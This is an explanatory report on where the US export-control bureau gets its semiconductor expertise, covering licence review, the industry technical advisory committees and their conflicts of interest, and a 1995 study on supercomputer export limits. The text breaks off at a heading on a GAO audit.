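# Where Export-Control Agencies Get Hardware Expertise: Industry Committees, Government Experts and Independent Analysts

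## What an export-control agency must know about chips, and who can tell it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls on dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technical knowledge with both civilian and military uses. A processor bought to recommend films, for example, can also help design a weapon. The bureau's rules on computer chips and the machines that make them contain many engineering quantities, and the people who understand those quantities best mostly work for the companies that the rules restrict. BIS also employs its own engineers and can ask the Defense and Energy Departments and the national laboratories for help, and researchers outside both government and the industry publish a good deal about chips.

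The bureau has two main divisions for export controls. Export Administration writes the rules and decides licence applications, while Export Enforcement investigates violations. According to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, BIS also checks on foreign buyers, keeps lists of foreign parties that pose a risk, and works with allied governments on common controls. In fiscal year 2023 it processed 37,943 licence applications, about 50 percent more than ten years earlier, and 3,700 requests from companies for an official product classification.

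### From a policy aim to a number

The Commerce Control List is the official list of controlled items. BIS's *Part 738*, the chapter of the export regulations on how to read the list, describes ten categories, including electronics (category 3) and computers (category 4). Each category has the same five groups: equipment, production machinery, materials, software and technology. Every entry has a code, such as 3A001, where "3" stands for electronics, "A" stands for equipment and components, and the last three digits fall in the range for national-security controls.

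To find out whether a sale needs a licence, an exporter takes the reasons for control from the item's control-list entry and looks them up on the Country Chart, a grid of countries against reasons. An X in the cell means the sale needs a licence unless an exception applies. BIS gives the invented example of a $10,000 shipment to Chad under an entry with national-security and anti-terrorism controls. Chad has an X for national security but not for anti-terrorism, and one X is enough to require a licence. The entry's exception for low-value shipments only covers those up to $5,000, so the exporter must find another exception or apply for a licence.

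All of this is more or less clerical once the entry exists. Officials have a harder job beforehand, deciding what the entry should describe. For chips, it is often a control parameter, a measurable property with a limit. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the worry behind the chip controls, which is that China would use advanced chips and supercomputers to build AI models that help its armed forces overtake those of the United States and its allies. Officials can't tell by inspecting chips whether they will be used this way, so they have to choose a property that tracks usefulness for such work, specify how to measure it, and set a numerical limit.

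Under a rule of January 2026, for example, BIS reviews sales of some chips to China case by case instead of presuming that it will deny them, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Eases Rules on Exports of Chips to China* explains. The rule covers chips, such as Nvidia's H200, with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026), a law firm's summary. Total processing performance combines the number of operations a chip can carry out each second with the length of the numbers it works on. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the processor and its memory.

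Other controls depend on the buyer and the use. BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* requires a licence even for many less advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a supercomputer in China. The newest control, in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers chips for data centres anywhere in the world that rent out a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. Deciding what volume is significant still takes technical judgement. The person who decides may not work at BIS, which announced the rule in November as the work of the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS 2026).

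When BIS does not want to wait for a new rule, it can send a company an is-informed letter, a private notice that a particular export now needs a licence because the risk of a forbidden use is too high. For the chip controls, only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, may give the notice, and a written version must follow any oral notice within two working days. Several neighbouring provisions let BIS stop even a shipment already on its way. BIS is using these letters more often, according to *Trade Compliance Flash*, a bulletin from the law firm Miller & Chevalier. Outsiders may learn of a letter only when the recipient discloses it. In April 2025 Nvidia and AMD disclosed in stock-market filings that the government now required licences for certain chips bound for China, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New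 Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reported. The government told Nvidia it was requiring a licence because the company's H20 chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

### How a licence application moves

President Clinton's *Executive Order 12981* (1995) set the procedure for reviewing licence applications, and Congress has since stated its view in the U.S. Code that licensing should stay consistent with that order. Congress now also requires licensing to include an assessment of how a sale would affect the American defence industry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*.

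*Part 750* gives BIS nine days from registering an application to check that the applicant has classified the item correctly and to ask for anything missing. Within the same nine days, BIS must approve the application, announce that it intends to deny it, return it because the sale needs no licence, or refer it to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State. The reviewing departments have ten days to point out gaps in the information and thirty to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and their legal basis, and one that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection.

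If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, whose chair decides. A dissenting department then has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, a group of senior officials that decides by majority vote. Further appeals go to the Export Administration Review Board, chaired by the Secretary of Commerce, and then to the President. The whole process should take no more than ninety days, not counting time spent waiting, for instance, for the applicant to answer questions or for American officials to check on the buyer abroad.

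Each department looks mainly at its own concerns. Energy's are nuclear, while State's range from missiles to human rights and sanctions. Defense concentrates on national security and regional stability, which cover advanced chips, so it is the most important reviewer for them. A unit of the Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA) handles the applications Defense reviews and is also DTSA's main source of technical analysis, according to DTSA's *Export Control Directorate*. The unit has a semiconductor group, according to the contact list in DTSA's *Export Control Directorate IPT Divisions*, and DTSA has advertised on USAJOBS, the federal recruitment site, for engineers and scientists to review applications. Energy works through the National Nuclear Security Administration, whose reviewers do a technical review and then two separate sign-offs. Staff at Savannah River National Laboratory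 help, as the laboratory's *Export Surge* describes.

Reviewers do not always see the whole file. BIS writes reports on how far it can trust a foreign buyer, but it keeps them on a classified site that only a few people at Defense and Energy can open. Energy officials told GAO that they sometimes do not know such a report exists. Some reviewers get around this by recommending denial, whatever they think of the sale, because a dispute obliges everyone to share their information.

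### Five technical questions

An export-control agency must answer five questions that require technical knowledge. The first four come up mostly when officials write a rule, and the fifth comes up with every license application.

The chip properties that matter depend on which uses the government fears. Simulating a nuclear explosion and training a language model both take a great deal of computing, but they use the hardware somewhat differently, and a limit on the wrong property may restrict harmless products and miss dangerous ones. The people who run this work and those who design chips for it know which properties matter. For weapons, they are mostly at the national laboratories and the Department of Defense, while for AI they are at the companies and among independent analysts who study how developers train their models.

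Deciding where to put the limit is harder, because nobody has all the necessary information. The decision depends partly on how much capability the feared use requires, and the best evidence on that may be secret. It also depends on what ordinary customers buy now and will buy in two years, which the sellers know. BIS staff have a partial view of both from intelligence reports and the thousands of applications they handle. A USAJOBS notice for a licensing specialist also lists bringing together government and industry experts to work out proposals for controls as one of the job's duties.

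Companies can also redesign a chip to avoid a rule. Suppose a rule covers every chip that scores above 100 on some measure of speed, and a company sells one that scores 120. Its engineers may be able to switch off part of the chip and sell it at 99. If twelve of the slower chips do about the same work as ten of the faster ones, the buyer mainly has to spend somewhat more on chips and electricity. If the chips lose a lot of time passing data to one another, the buyer may be much worse off. The company's engineers know in detail how cheaply and how soon they could make such a version. An outsider can often tell from the published specifications that a redesign is possible, but the specifications don't show whether a company plans one.

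Foreign supply matters because a control does little good if the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere. Under the chip and supercomputer controls, BIS reviews an application case by case where a foreign-made product outside the controls performs the same function. Judging whether it does takes a lot of engineering knowledge. A foreign machine may have matching specifications but break down every week, or its maker may be able to build only five a year. An exporter's sales staff hear about rival products early because they lose orders to them. Analysts who read the foreign technical press or take rival chips apart can check some of what the sales staff report.

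Finally, an application has to describe the item and its use correctly. Defense reviewers check whether the technical information is accurate and consistent, whether the item suits the stated use, and whether the buyer is genuine, according to DTSA's *Defense Technology Security Reviews*. The item is easier to verify than its use. The January 2026 rule requires a qualified outside laboratory to confirm the chip's performance, rather than relying on the exporter's word. But a laboratory cannot test what a buyer will do with the chip, and the exporter may know as little about that as the government does.

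| Question | Who is likely to know best | What that source wants |
|---|---|---|
| Which property matters for the feared use? | National laboratories and Defense reviewers for weapons; company engineers and independent analysts for AI | Laboratories want good machines from the same suppliers; Defense puts security first and loses no sales; companies want their products left out |
| Where should the limit lie? | Defense for the military need; companies for ordinary demand; BIS staff for a partial view of both | Defense as above; companies want a limit above what they sell; BIS has to answer to both camps |
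| Can a company redesign a product to pass under it? | The company's engineers, then independent analysts | The company wants to sell the new version; analysts want readers, funders or clients |
| Do foreign suppliers offer the same thing? | Exporters' sales staff; analysts who follow foreign makers | A "yes" helps the exporter's case for a licence; analysts as above |
| Is the application accurate? | The exporter, with BIS staff and the Defense and Energy reviewers as a check | The exporter wants approval; officials want to avoid a mistake and meet the deadline |

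### The information advantage

Company engineers and sales staff appear in nearly every row of that table. A regulated company's information advantage is what it knows about its products, plans and customers that the regulator does not. It helps to consider the three separately because a regulator can learn about some much more easily than others.

Product facts are the easiest to learn, at least once a chip is on sale, because anyone who can buy one can measure its speed. It is harder to tell from outside whether a buyer could switch disabled circuits back on, or how ten thousand of the chips behave when they work together.

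Officials cannot buy and test a chip that has not been released. Chips take years to design, so while officials are discussing a limit, a company may already know which of its unreleased products will fall on each side of it. Unless the company chooses to tell them, or they know enough to ask, officials will set the limit without knowing that those products exist.

The company keeps records of its sales and customers, and BIS can ask for them, but it has to know what to ask about. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that it suspected of breaking the export rules. According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), in May 2025 investigators requested Nvidia's records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and agents visited the company's premises the following month. The January 2026 rule instead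 makes disclosure a condition of applying. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg note that the exporter must state how many of the chips it has shipped within the United States and certify that sales to China will not delay American orders.

Companies also volunteer a lot of information. They send people to the industry committees that advise on control parameters, which BIS's *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)* describes, and they brief officials in private. They can also comment on published rules. BIS allowed sixty days for comments on the November 2026 rule and let companies mark trade secrets as confidential, in which case the public sees only an edited version. Defense Department reviewers meet companies regularly to discuss where technology is going, according to DTSA's *Export Control Directorate RIO Division*. A government engineer's opinion may therefore rest partly on what a company said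 recently.

Chip designers lack information too. They normally have no access to the intelligence that BIS and Defense can consult, and may not know what a foreign army is trying to build.

A company's advice can lead to a bad rule even if nobody lied. A company might tell BIS that nobody will want a slowed-down version of its chip, only for that version to sell in huge numbers a year later. The company may have misjudged the market, which is an honest error. Or it may have reported its current surveys accurately but left out a cheaper model it was already planning, which is selective disclosure. In a third case, the company tells BIS everything, including its plans for the slowed-down chip, and argues in good faith that selling it would do no harm. The problem then is that the company's interests differ from the government's, since companies that profit from an export tend to take a relaxed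 view of its risks.

Officials can guard against honest error by getting a second opinion, running a test, or setting a date to review the limit. These measures do little about selective disclosure, for which officials need the right to demand particular facts and a penalty for withholding them. They have both when a company applies for a licence, because under BIS's *Part 750* a false statement or a concealed material fact makes the licence void from the day of issue. But that provision covers only applications and their supporting papers, so it does not penalise a company for keeping quiet about its plans while officials are still deciding where to set a limit. If the company and the agency simply have different interests, more disclosure will not help, since no fact is missing. BIS then needs people who understand the hardware well enough to disagree with the company and who do not depend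 on selling it.

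## The industry advisory committees, 1972 to 2024

Congress created the Commerce Department's oldest standing source of outside technical advice largely to help exporters. The Equal Export Opportunity Act of 1972 required the department to appoint a technical advisory committee (TAC) of industry and government members when a large enough part of an industry asked for one. American companies had complained that they faced tighter controls than their competitors in allied countries. Through a committee, they could tell officials, for example, which goods foreign buyers could already get elsewhere.

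The Export Administration Act of 1979 kept the committees, and BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 730*, an annex to the export regulations, gives the procedure for forming them. Any company whose products are under national-security controls, or may soon be, can ask for a committee. BIS must set one up if the products are technically hard to evaluate and a "substantial segment" of the industry wants it. A substantial segment is 30 percent of the producers, at least three producers that together account for 30 percent of the output, or 20 percent of the producers if they account for 20 percent of the output.

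Congress repealed most of the 1979 Act in August 2018, when it passed the Export Control Reform Act. The new law kept the old regulations in force until they are changed, according to a footnote in BIS's 2025 *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee Charter*. The exporters' right to a committee therefore survives in a regulation that still cites the repealed statute.

BIS had six committees in 2008, according to its *Technical Advisory Committees; Notice of Recruitment of Private-Sector Members* (2008), and seven by April 2019, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2019). BIS's *Technical Advisory Committees; Notice of Recruitment of Members* (2023) lists six again, covering the following subjects.

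| Committee | Subject |
|---|---|
| Information Systems (ISTAC) | Electronics, computers, telecommunications and information security (categories 3, 4 and 5 of the Commerce Control List) |
| Materials and Equipment | Materials, chemicals, microorganisms and toxins, and the processing of materials (categories 1 and 2) |
| Sensors and Instrumentation | Sensors and lasers (category 6) |
| Transportation and Related Equipment | Navigation, ships, propulsion and space vehicles (categories 7, 8 and 9) |
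| Regulations and Procedures | The export regulations as a whole and how BIS applies them |
| Emerging Technology (ETTAC) | Technologies that may develop over the next five to ten years |

ISTAC matters most for this subject because it advised on category 3, which covers both chips and the machines that make them. By November 2026, the only committees BIS listed were ETTAC and a new one on deregulation.

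### The committee on emerging technologies

A committee that works through one part of the control list can easily miss a technology that isn't on it. BIS first tried to fill this gap in 2008, after a dispute about deemed exports. A deemed export is the release of controlled know-how to a foreigner inside the United States, such as a doctoral student from China working in an American laboratory. In December 2007 an advisory committee on these rules recommended that outside scientists and engineers review the list of affected technologies from scratch every year, according to BIS's *Establishment of the Emerging Technology and Research Advisory Committee* (2008).

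Unlike the industry-based committees, the new committee, ETRAC, drew most of its members from outside industry. *BIS Announces Appointment of ETRAC Members* (2008) names 23 people. Twelve worked at civilian universities, six at companies such as Cisco and Raytheon, and two at the nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. The other three came from a foundation, the Air Force's graduate school and MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. BIS asked them which new technologies might have military uses, which controls mattered most for national security, and how the controls affected research.

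The 2018 Act required a committee of this kind. BIS began recruiting members that August. In its *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee (ETTAC); Notice of Recruitment of Private-Sector Members*, it asked for advice on "chokepoint technologies", such as those that could gravely threaten the United States if an adversary developed them first. According to BIS's *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee Charter*, filed in June 2024, ETTAC should also watch for foreign ownership of such technologies and attempts to evade the controls. ETTAC's findings go into the Commerce Secretary's annual report to Congress.

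ETTAC can have up to forty members, not counting government employees, from universities, industry and federal laboratories. They are supposed to be leading engineers and scientists in their fields. Congress exempted ETTAC from several parts of the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), the general law on outside advice to federal agencies, so the public has no right under FACA to attend its meetings or read its records. Members can more easily discuss a technology before rivals have noticed it, but outsiders cannot tell whose advice BIS took.

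### From a recruitment notice to a closed session

BIS recruits committee members through notices like the one of April 2023, which gave candidates sixty days to send a résumé. Candidates had to be American citizens and could not be registered as foreign agents or represent a company that a foreign government controls. They also had to promise to attend about four meetings a year, of one or two days each, and to help draft recommendations between meetings. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the members, who need a Secret clearance to see classified material.

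Members are unpaid, and under the 2023 notice they pay for their own travel. This probably favours people whose employers have a commercial reason to send them to Washington. The committees cost BIS very little. The ISTAC charter allows up to sixty members and puts the annual cost at $53,182, including about a third of one employee's time.

Industry members may serve for no more than four consecutive years. They elect their own chair, although the ISTAC charter lets the Secretary suggest candidates. In July 2007 ISTAC re-elected Jonathan Wise of Agilent, which makes test instruments, and Henry Brandt of IBM as co-chairs, according to minutes from BIS (2007). Wise was still opening ISTAC's meetings in November 2012. The limit covers only consecutive years, so he may have left and come back, but it did not stop some people from being involved for a long time.

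A BIS employee must approve each agenda, attend the whole meeting, and end it early if the public interest requires. BIS must announce ordinary committee meetings at least twenty days ahead. Anyone may submit a written statement or ask to speak if there is time. Outsiders with no product to sell have attended ISTAC's open sessions. In November 2012, for example, Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union spoke to the committee about the trade in undisclosed software flaws.

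The committee can then exclude the public. ISTAC was due to discuss "pre-decisional changes to the Commerce Control List" in the closed part of its October 2024 meeting, according to BIS's *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee; Notice of Partially Closed Meeting* (2024). Company employees therefore discuss rules there before BIS has decided on them. BIS says on its committees page that members must keep those discussions strictly confidential. The ISTAC charter contains no penalty for breaking this rule, though the ordinary laws on classified information still apply.

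### Following a request through the minutes

Many entries on the control list come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries agree on common controls for weapons and dual-use goods. A company that wants to loosen one of these entries usually has to persuade its own government to propose the change there. In the 2000s, a company drafted a proposal, discussed it in an ISTAC working group and sent it to BIS by August. If the American government adopted the proposal, the State Department submitted it to Wassenaar, where any member country could block it. If the members agreed to the change, BIS then had to write it into its own regulations.

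BIS officials helped improve the drafts. At ISTAC's July 2006 meeting, Bernie Kritzer, a BIS official, explained what evidence would support a claim that China already made a product. According to BIS's minutes, he said companies should show whether American technology had gone into it and compare its performance with that of American models. At the same meeting another official, Brian Baker, told Wise what extra information would strengthen a proposal to relax controls on amplifiers. None of this is improper, but it meant that officials were helping applicants prepare requests the officials would later judge.

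Officials did not accept every request from industry. In July 2007 ISTAC heard that the government could not consider loosening the limit on analog-to-digital converters in 2008. These chips turn a continuous signal, such as a radar echo, into numbers. By late 2012 the converter limits had changed once, in 2010, and industry was asking for another update. The committee did not always favor looser limits either. Its minutes show that in April 2007 it decided there was no technical case yet for relaxing one of the telecommunications limits.

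The best-documented request concerns dry etching, a step in chipmaking in which an electrically charged gas cuts patterns into a silicon wafer. In November 2012 ISTAC's working group on chipmaking equipment reported that it had asked BIS to seek the removal of the control on dry-etching machines, according to BIS's *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee (ISTAC) Minutes of Meeting* (2012). The group argued that the machines are "non-deterministic" and so do not fit the usual wording of a control. This seems to mean that the results depend too much on how the user runs the machine for a fixed specification to describe what it can do.

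The control was still in place in July 2014, when SEMI, the trade association of companies that supply chipmakers, tried a different approach and filed a formal claim that Chinese factories already produced comparable machines. The claim covered tools that could make features of 65 nanometres or less with little variation across the wafer, according to BIS's *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014). SEMI also gave BIS a detailed analysis of Chinese production, as Electronic Design's *SEMI wins semiconductor etch equipment export control ruling* reported. BIS's assessment was the first of its kind in more than twenty years.

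BIS agreed with SEMI in February 2015. BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination* (2015) announced the finding and a proposal to remove the control, for the State Department to submit to Wassenaar. The decision came more than two years after the ISTAC meeting, and by then the argument had changed from the nature of the machines to the existence of Chinese ones. The published record does not prove that ISTAC's advice caused the decision, but it shows that companies had several routes to the same officials. SEMI staff had spoken at ISTAC meetings for years, and committee rules let any company take its case directly to the Commerce Department.

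The Chinese machines may well have been as good as SEMI said, but the main evidence came from SEMI itself, whose members wanted to sell more machines to China. In 2023 BIS reimposed controls on some advanced etching tools.

### What a company employee may do on a committee

FACA, which also dates from 1972, requires an advisory committee to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and requires agencies to prevent special interests from having an inappropriate influence on the advice. BIS's own procedure is narrower and requires the agency to consider the size, location and products of industry members' companies when it selects them. A large chipmaker from California, a small one from Texas and a toolmaker from Oregon would help to meet that test, even if all three wanted looser controls.

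The ethics rules depend on a member's legal status. A representative member speaks for an interest, such as a company or an industry. The government does not treat representatives as employees, so criminal conflict-of-interest law does not apply to them. A special government employee is an outsider engaged for no more than 130 days in a year, with or without pay, who is supposed to give independent judgement.

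Section 208 of the federal criminal code forbids special government employees to take a substantial part in a particular matter that affects their own finances or those of their outside employer. The maximum sentence is a year in prison, or five years if the violation was wilful. Special government employees usually also have to disclose their financial interests to the agency.

ISTAC's outside members are representatives, and its charter states that they are not special government employees. The ETTAC charter describes private-sector members as "presenting the views and interests of an entity, organization, or industry". The Commerce Department uses the stricter status elsewhere. A 2023 membership list from NTIS, the department's technical information service, lists outside members of its advisory board as special government employees, including the chairman, who was a chief technology officer.

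Suppose BIS tells a closed ISTAC session that it may control every chip that scores above 100 on some measure, and a member's employer is about to release one that scores 105. As a representative, the member can argue for a limit of 110, draft the wording, and join the committee in recommending it. The charter does not require the member to leave the room or to mention the new chip. Afterwards the member is not allowed to tell colleagues what BIS is considering, but still works for a company that has to decide which chips to build.

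If the same person were a special government employee, an exemption in the ethics regulations would still let them work on general rules that affect their employer only as one company among many. If thirty companies sold chips near the limit, the member's job would probably not prevent them from taking part, though owning shares in the employer might. If the limit caught only the employer's new chip, the member would have to withdraw or get a waiver. The stricter status therefore matters most for control parameters that affect only one or two companies. Chip limits can easily do this, because so few companies make the most advanced chips.

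Representatives are useful because an official who wants to know how a rule would affect Intel needs to ask someone who is legally allowed to speak about Intel. But officials have to treat the answer as the view of an interested party.

### Who sits on the committees

In April 2026 Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman from Texas, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the technical advisory boards had for too long been "made up solely of industry voices". He was arguing for his bill to change their membership, according to *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (2026), a statement from his office.

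Membership of ISTAC, the most important committee for chips, is hard to check. In March 2026 BIS's *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee (ISTAC)* page showed only "Coming soon" in place of a member list. Old minutes give some idea of who took part. In July 2004 BIS welcomed new members from Intel and the chip-design software company Synopsys and a returning member from Qualcomm, according to BIS's *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee* (2004). In 2006 an employee of the toolmaker Applied Materials and another from SEMI were leading work on a possible proposal about chipmaking machines.

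In August 2026, BIS's *Regulations and Procedures Technical Advisory Committee (RPTAC)* page listed nine people. Six worked for large companies, including Apple, Boeing and the Japanese chipmaker Renesas, one for a trade consultancy, and one for Sandia National Laboratories. The page gave no employer for the chair. Most of the job titles were in trade compliance or law. That suits a committee on procedures, but these members would not be much help to an official who wants to know how a chip works.

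ETTAC had a different mix of members. Of the first ten alphabetically on BIS's March 2026 list, six were university professors or deans, one of whom was also a company's chief technology officer. The other four worked for Qualcomm, Applied Materials, Lockheed Martin and General Dynamics.

McCaul's statement is wrong if taken literally, because professors have sat on the emerging-technology committees since 2008 and government officials have belonged to the ordinary ones for much longer. A 1990s roster from the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), *Sensors & Instrumentation Technical Advisory Committee*, includes staff from the Defense and State Departments. The 2023 recruitment notice also describes the committees as drawn from industry, academia and the government.

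He is much closer to the truth about the outside members of the older committees. An earlier U.S. Department of Commerce charter for the sensors committee provided for members from industry and government only, and said the industry members should be a cross-section of the sensors industry. The 2008 recruitment notice did not mention academia either. Officials on a committee can argue with the companies, but BIS could have consulted them anyway. Professors are more independent of chip sales, although universities have their own interest in looser rules on research and foreign students.

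### Industry influence and the case for the committees

McCaul had already criticised BIS as chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. In December 2023 he released the results of a ninety-day review, which the committee summarised in *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023). The full report (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024) concludes that BIS too often puts the commercial interests of individual companies before national security, and says that licensing officials must not see themselves as "the voice of business".

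The review attributes this mainly to BIS's place in a department whose job is to increase exports. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of BIS, told the House committee that the bureau sees itself more as an export promotion agency than as a security regulator. Many current and former officials, whom the review does not name, made similar complaints about BIS's place in the department. The review also found a severe lack of subject experts. A former official said that only one BIS employee was proficient in Mandarin when the official worked there. None of the review's recommendations concerns the advisory committees.

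The review reports that BIS approved nearly 90 percent of applications in 2021 to send items on the control list to China. A high approval rate can mean that officials are lenient, but it can also mean that companies don't apply for sales they expect BIS to refuse. The figures on disputes between departments are stronger evidence. Over fiscal years 2017 to 2019, the Operating Committee, which a BIS official chairs, decided 412 cases without agreement among the departments, and in 60 of them, about one in seven, the decision went against the majority. However, the review does not state how many of the 60 were approvals, so it is unclear whether BIS overruled the other departments in favor of exporters.

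The review also criticises BIS for removing controls in 2015 on some chipmaking tools for China, a year after the Chinese government had created a $150 billion fund to build chip factories. It mentions lithography, the printing of circuit patterns, but not etching. The same objection applies to the etching decision of February 2015. If China is already building an industry with state money, the first Chinese machines give an official who cares about lost sales a reason to drop the control, but they give less reason to one who wants to slow the industry down, at least while those machines are few or unreliable.

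The review also finds little progress on the task ETTAC was founded to do. Congress told BIS in 2018 to identify emerging technologies and "foundational" ones, which the review describes as items that BIS once controlled and may need to control again. Five years later, BIS had issued no controls on foundational technologies. Nearly all its controls on emerging ones had gone through Wassenaar, which usually takes several years, and by then a technology is often no longer new. A committee can suggest early controls but cannot make BIS adopt them.

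Companies defend the committees as a practical necessity. In a survey report, the US-China Business Council (2026) calls them a critical way to help calibrate rules, get unclear ones explained and learn which regulations are coming. Advance notice benefits the companies, not BIS. It may be harmless, since firms can comply more easily with a rule they expect, but it also gives them time to plan products around the rule.

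The minutes support the claim that badly drawn parameters catch harmless goods. In July 2007 a participant proposed freeing short-range wireless devices, such as Bluetooth devices, from encryption controls. The draft defined them as having a range of no more than 100 metres. Others said range might be a poor control parameter because it depends on the surroundings and a better antenna can increase it. Someone suggested exempting devices that follow published technical standards instead, and the group then argued about whether there were too many standards for this to work. A BIS official working alone could easily have missed some of these problems.

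Companies' close reading of the rules sometimes also helps to close loopholes. In 2006 BIS was preparing a rule on exports that might help China's armed forces. A participant at ISTAC's July meeting noticed that the draft would control certain software but exempt the same software if its maker added trivial encryption. The committee then discussed the flaw in closed session.

The committees' own proposals were more one-sided. At the November 2012 meeting, Wise went through twelve proposals from industry for the next Wassenaar round. Six would have deleted a control, including the one on supercomputers, and three more would have raised a limit or exempted a product. The other three would have reworded or adjusted existing entries. None would have added a control. Some of the deletions were easy to defend, such as those for tape recorders that hard drives were replacing. Government departments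 can propose new controls, so industry's list did not have to be balanced. But a bureau that relied on the committees for ideas would hear much more about which controls to remove than about which to add.

Some good, honest advice from the same meeting later went out of date. Brandt explained that the official measure of computer speed counted only arithmetic on 64-bit numbers because computers that worked with shorter numbers were not precise enough for the uses that worried the government. This made sense for simulating weapons. AI developers later found that they could train their models with much shorter numbers, and BIS now uses a measure for AI chips that counts those operations too.

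## Advice on supercomputer limits, 1993 to 2006

In 1995 the Commerce and Defense Departments asked three outside researchers how powerful a computer American companies should be allowed to export without a licence. Computer makers had wanted a higher limit for years, and they held much of the information the researchers needed. The researchers published their reasoning, unlike the industry committees, which discussed new limits in closed session. Government auditors later examined the published reasoning in detail.

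### Measuring a supercomputer

The United States and Japan agreed in 1984 to control supercomputer exports together. For seven years they worked from a list of the ten or so fastest machines, according to Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's *Building on the Basics* (1995). The two governments did not publish the terms, and American manufacturers came to feel that licensing decisions were arbitrary and that Japanese companies were treated more leniently.

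In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a numerical measure, Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), which the Western allies' Cold War export-control body had adopted the year before. CTP is the number of operations a computer's hardware could in theory carry out each second, adjusted for the length of the numbers it works on. It is expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). According to GAO, a 1998 desktop computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip scored about 408 MTOPS. CTP leaves out software and gives little weight to how fast data moves inside the machine, so two computers with the same score could perform very differently on a particular job.

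| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Agreement with Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Commerce rule, after new talks with Japan |
| January 1996 | 10,000 for countries such as South Korea; 7,000 for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military buyers in countries such as China and Russia | Commerce rule, after the 1995 study |
| 2002 | 190,000 | Decision by the President |

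The limit of 195 MTOPS soon covered machines that few people would have called supercomputers. Makers of workstations, powerful desktop computers for engineers and designers, had to meet the same costly security conditions as Cray. When President Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the limit because the company's products now exceeded it. That September an administration committee on export promotion proposed 2,000 MTOPS, in a report subtitled "U.S. Exports = U.S. Jobs". The talks with Japan settled on 1,500 MTOPS.

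The companies' argument was reasonable, since a fixed limit on a fast-improving product ends up covering office equipment. But Goodman and colleagues also found that the government tended to put off each review until industry pressure had built up, which let the companies largely decide when the limits were reviewed.

### A lower and an upper bound

The 1995 study came out of preparations for another round of talks with Japan. Officials at Commerce and Defense sponsored it, and a Commerce contract paid for it, with further support from the Carnegie Corporation (a private foundation) and the universities involved. Seymour Goodman, a professor at the University of Arizona and a fellow at Stanford, wrote it with Peter Wolcott, who studied high-performance computing at the University of Nebraska, and Grey Burkhart, who ran an engineering consultancy in Virginia. They had about three months to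 complete it.

They argued that a limit makes sense only if some important military problems require powerful computers, some countries of concern can work on those problems, and governments can keep the computers away from those countries. If all three conditions hold, a workable limit lies between a lower and an upper bound.

The lower bound is the computing power that the countries of concern could get anyway. Goodman and colleagues defined it as the power of the best computer available in those countries or the best "uncontrollable" Western one, whichever was faster. To judge whether a Western computer was uncontrollable, they looked at its size, how many its maker sold and through whom, and how easily a customer could upgrade it. Makers of traditional supercomputers usually sold them directly and helped to install and run them, so they knew where the machines were. Digital Equipment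 Corporation, by contrast, sold its whole range through dealers and other resellers, and dealt directly only with large corporate customers. Owners of many of the newer multiprocessor workstations could add processors by switching the machine off and inserting circuit boards.

The researchers assumed a mature market would develop within two years of a model's launch, after which they thought the government could no longer track that model. They put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

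The upper bound depends on military uses. If an important military job needs a computer slightly more powerful than the lower bound, setting the limit above that computer's performance would allow the export of machines that can do the job. The researchers interviewed people who did such work, asked them what was the smallest computer they could usefully do it on, and looked up that computer's CTP. They also had a Defense Department database of about 700 applications.

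The slowest computer that could do a job was often much slower than the one people used. The designers of the F-22 fighter moved to faster machines as these came out, but they could have managed without a supercomputer. Deadlines could raise the minimum speed needed, because a computer that takes a week to break a code is little use if the message only matters today.

From the interviews and the database, the researchers identified a group of research and design applications that started at roughly 7,000 MTOPS and a group of military operations applications that started at 10,000, including detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles. A cautious government could therefore set its limit near 5,000, while one that wanted to protect only the applications in the study could go almost to 7,000. The researchers also allowed for leaving a few applications unprotected if the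 market for the computers was large enough.

The study predicted that this room for choice would not last. It expected the lower bound to pass 7,000 in 1996 or 1997, after which controls could no longer protect the first group of applications. It recommended that the government repeat the exercise at least once a year.

They acknowledged weaknesses in their evidence. Data on military users' needs was often poor or missing, and they had no time for follow-up visits. For the lower bound, they relied partly on company representatives, who supplied corporate data and their views of where the industry was going. Those companies could sell more if the lower bound came out high.

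### GAO's audit of the 1996 limits

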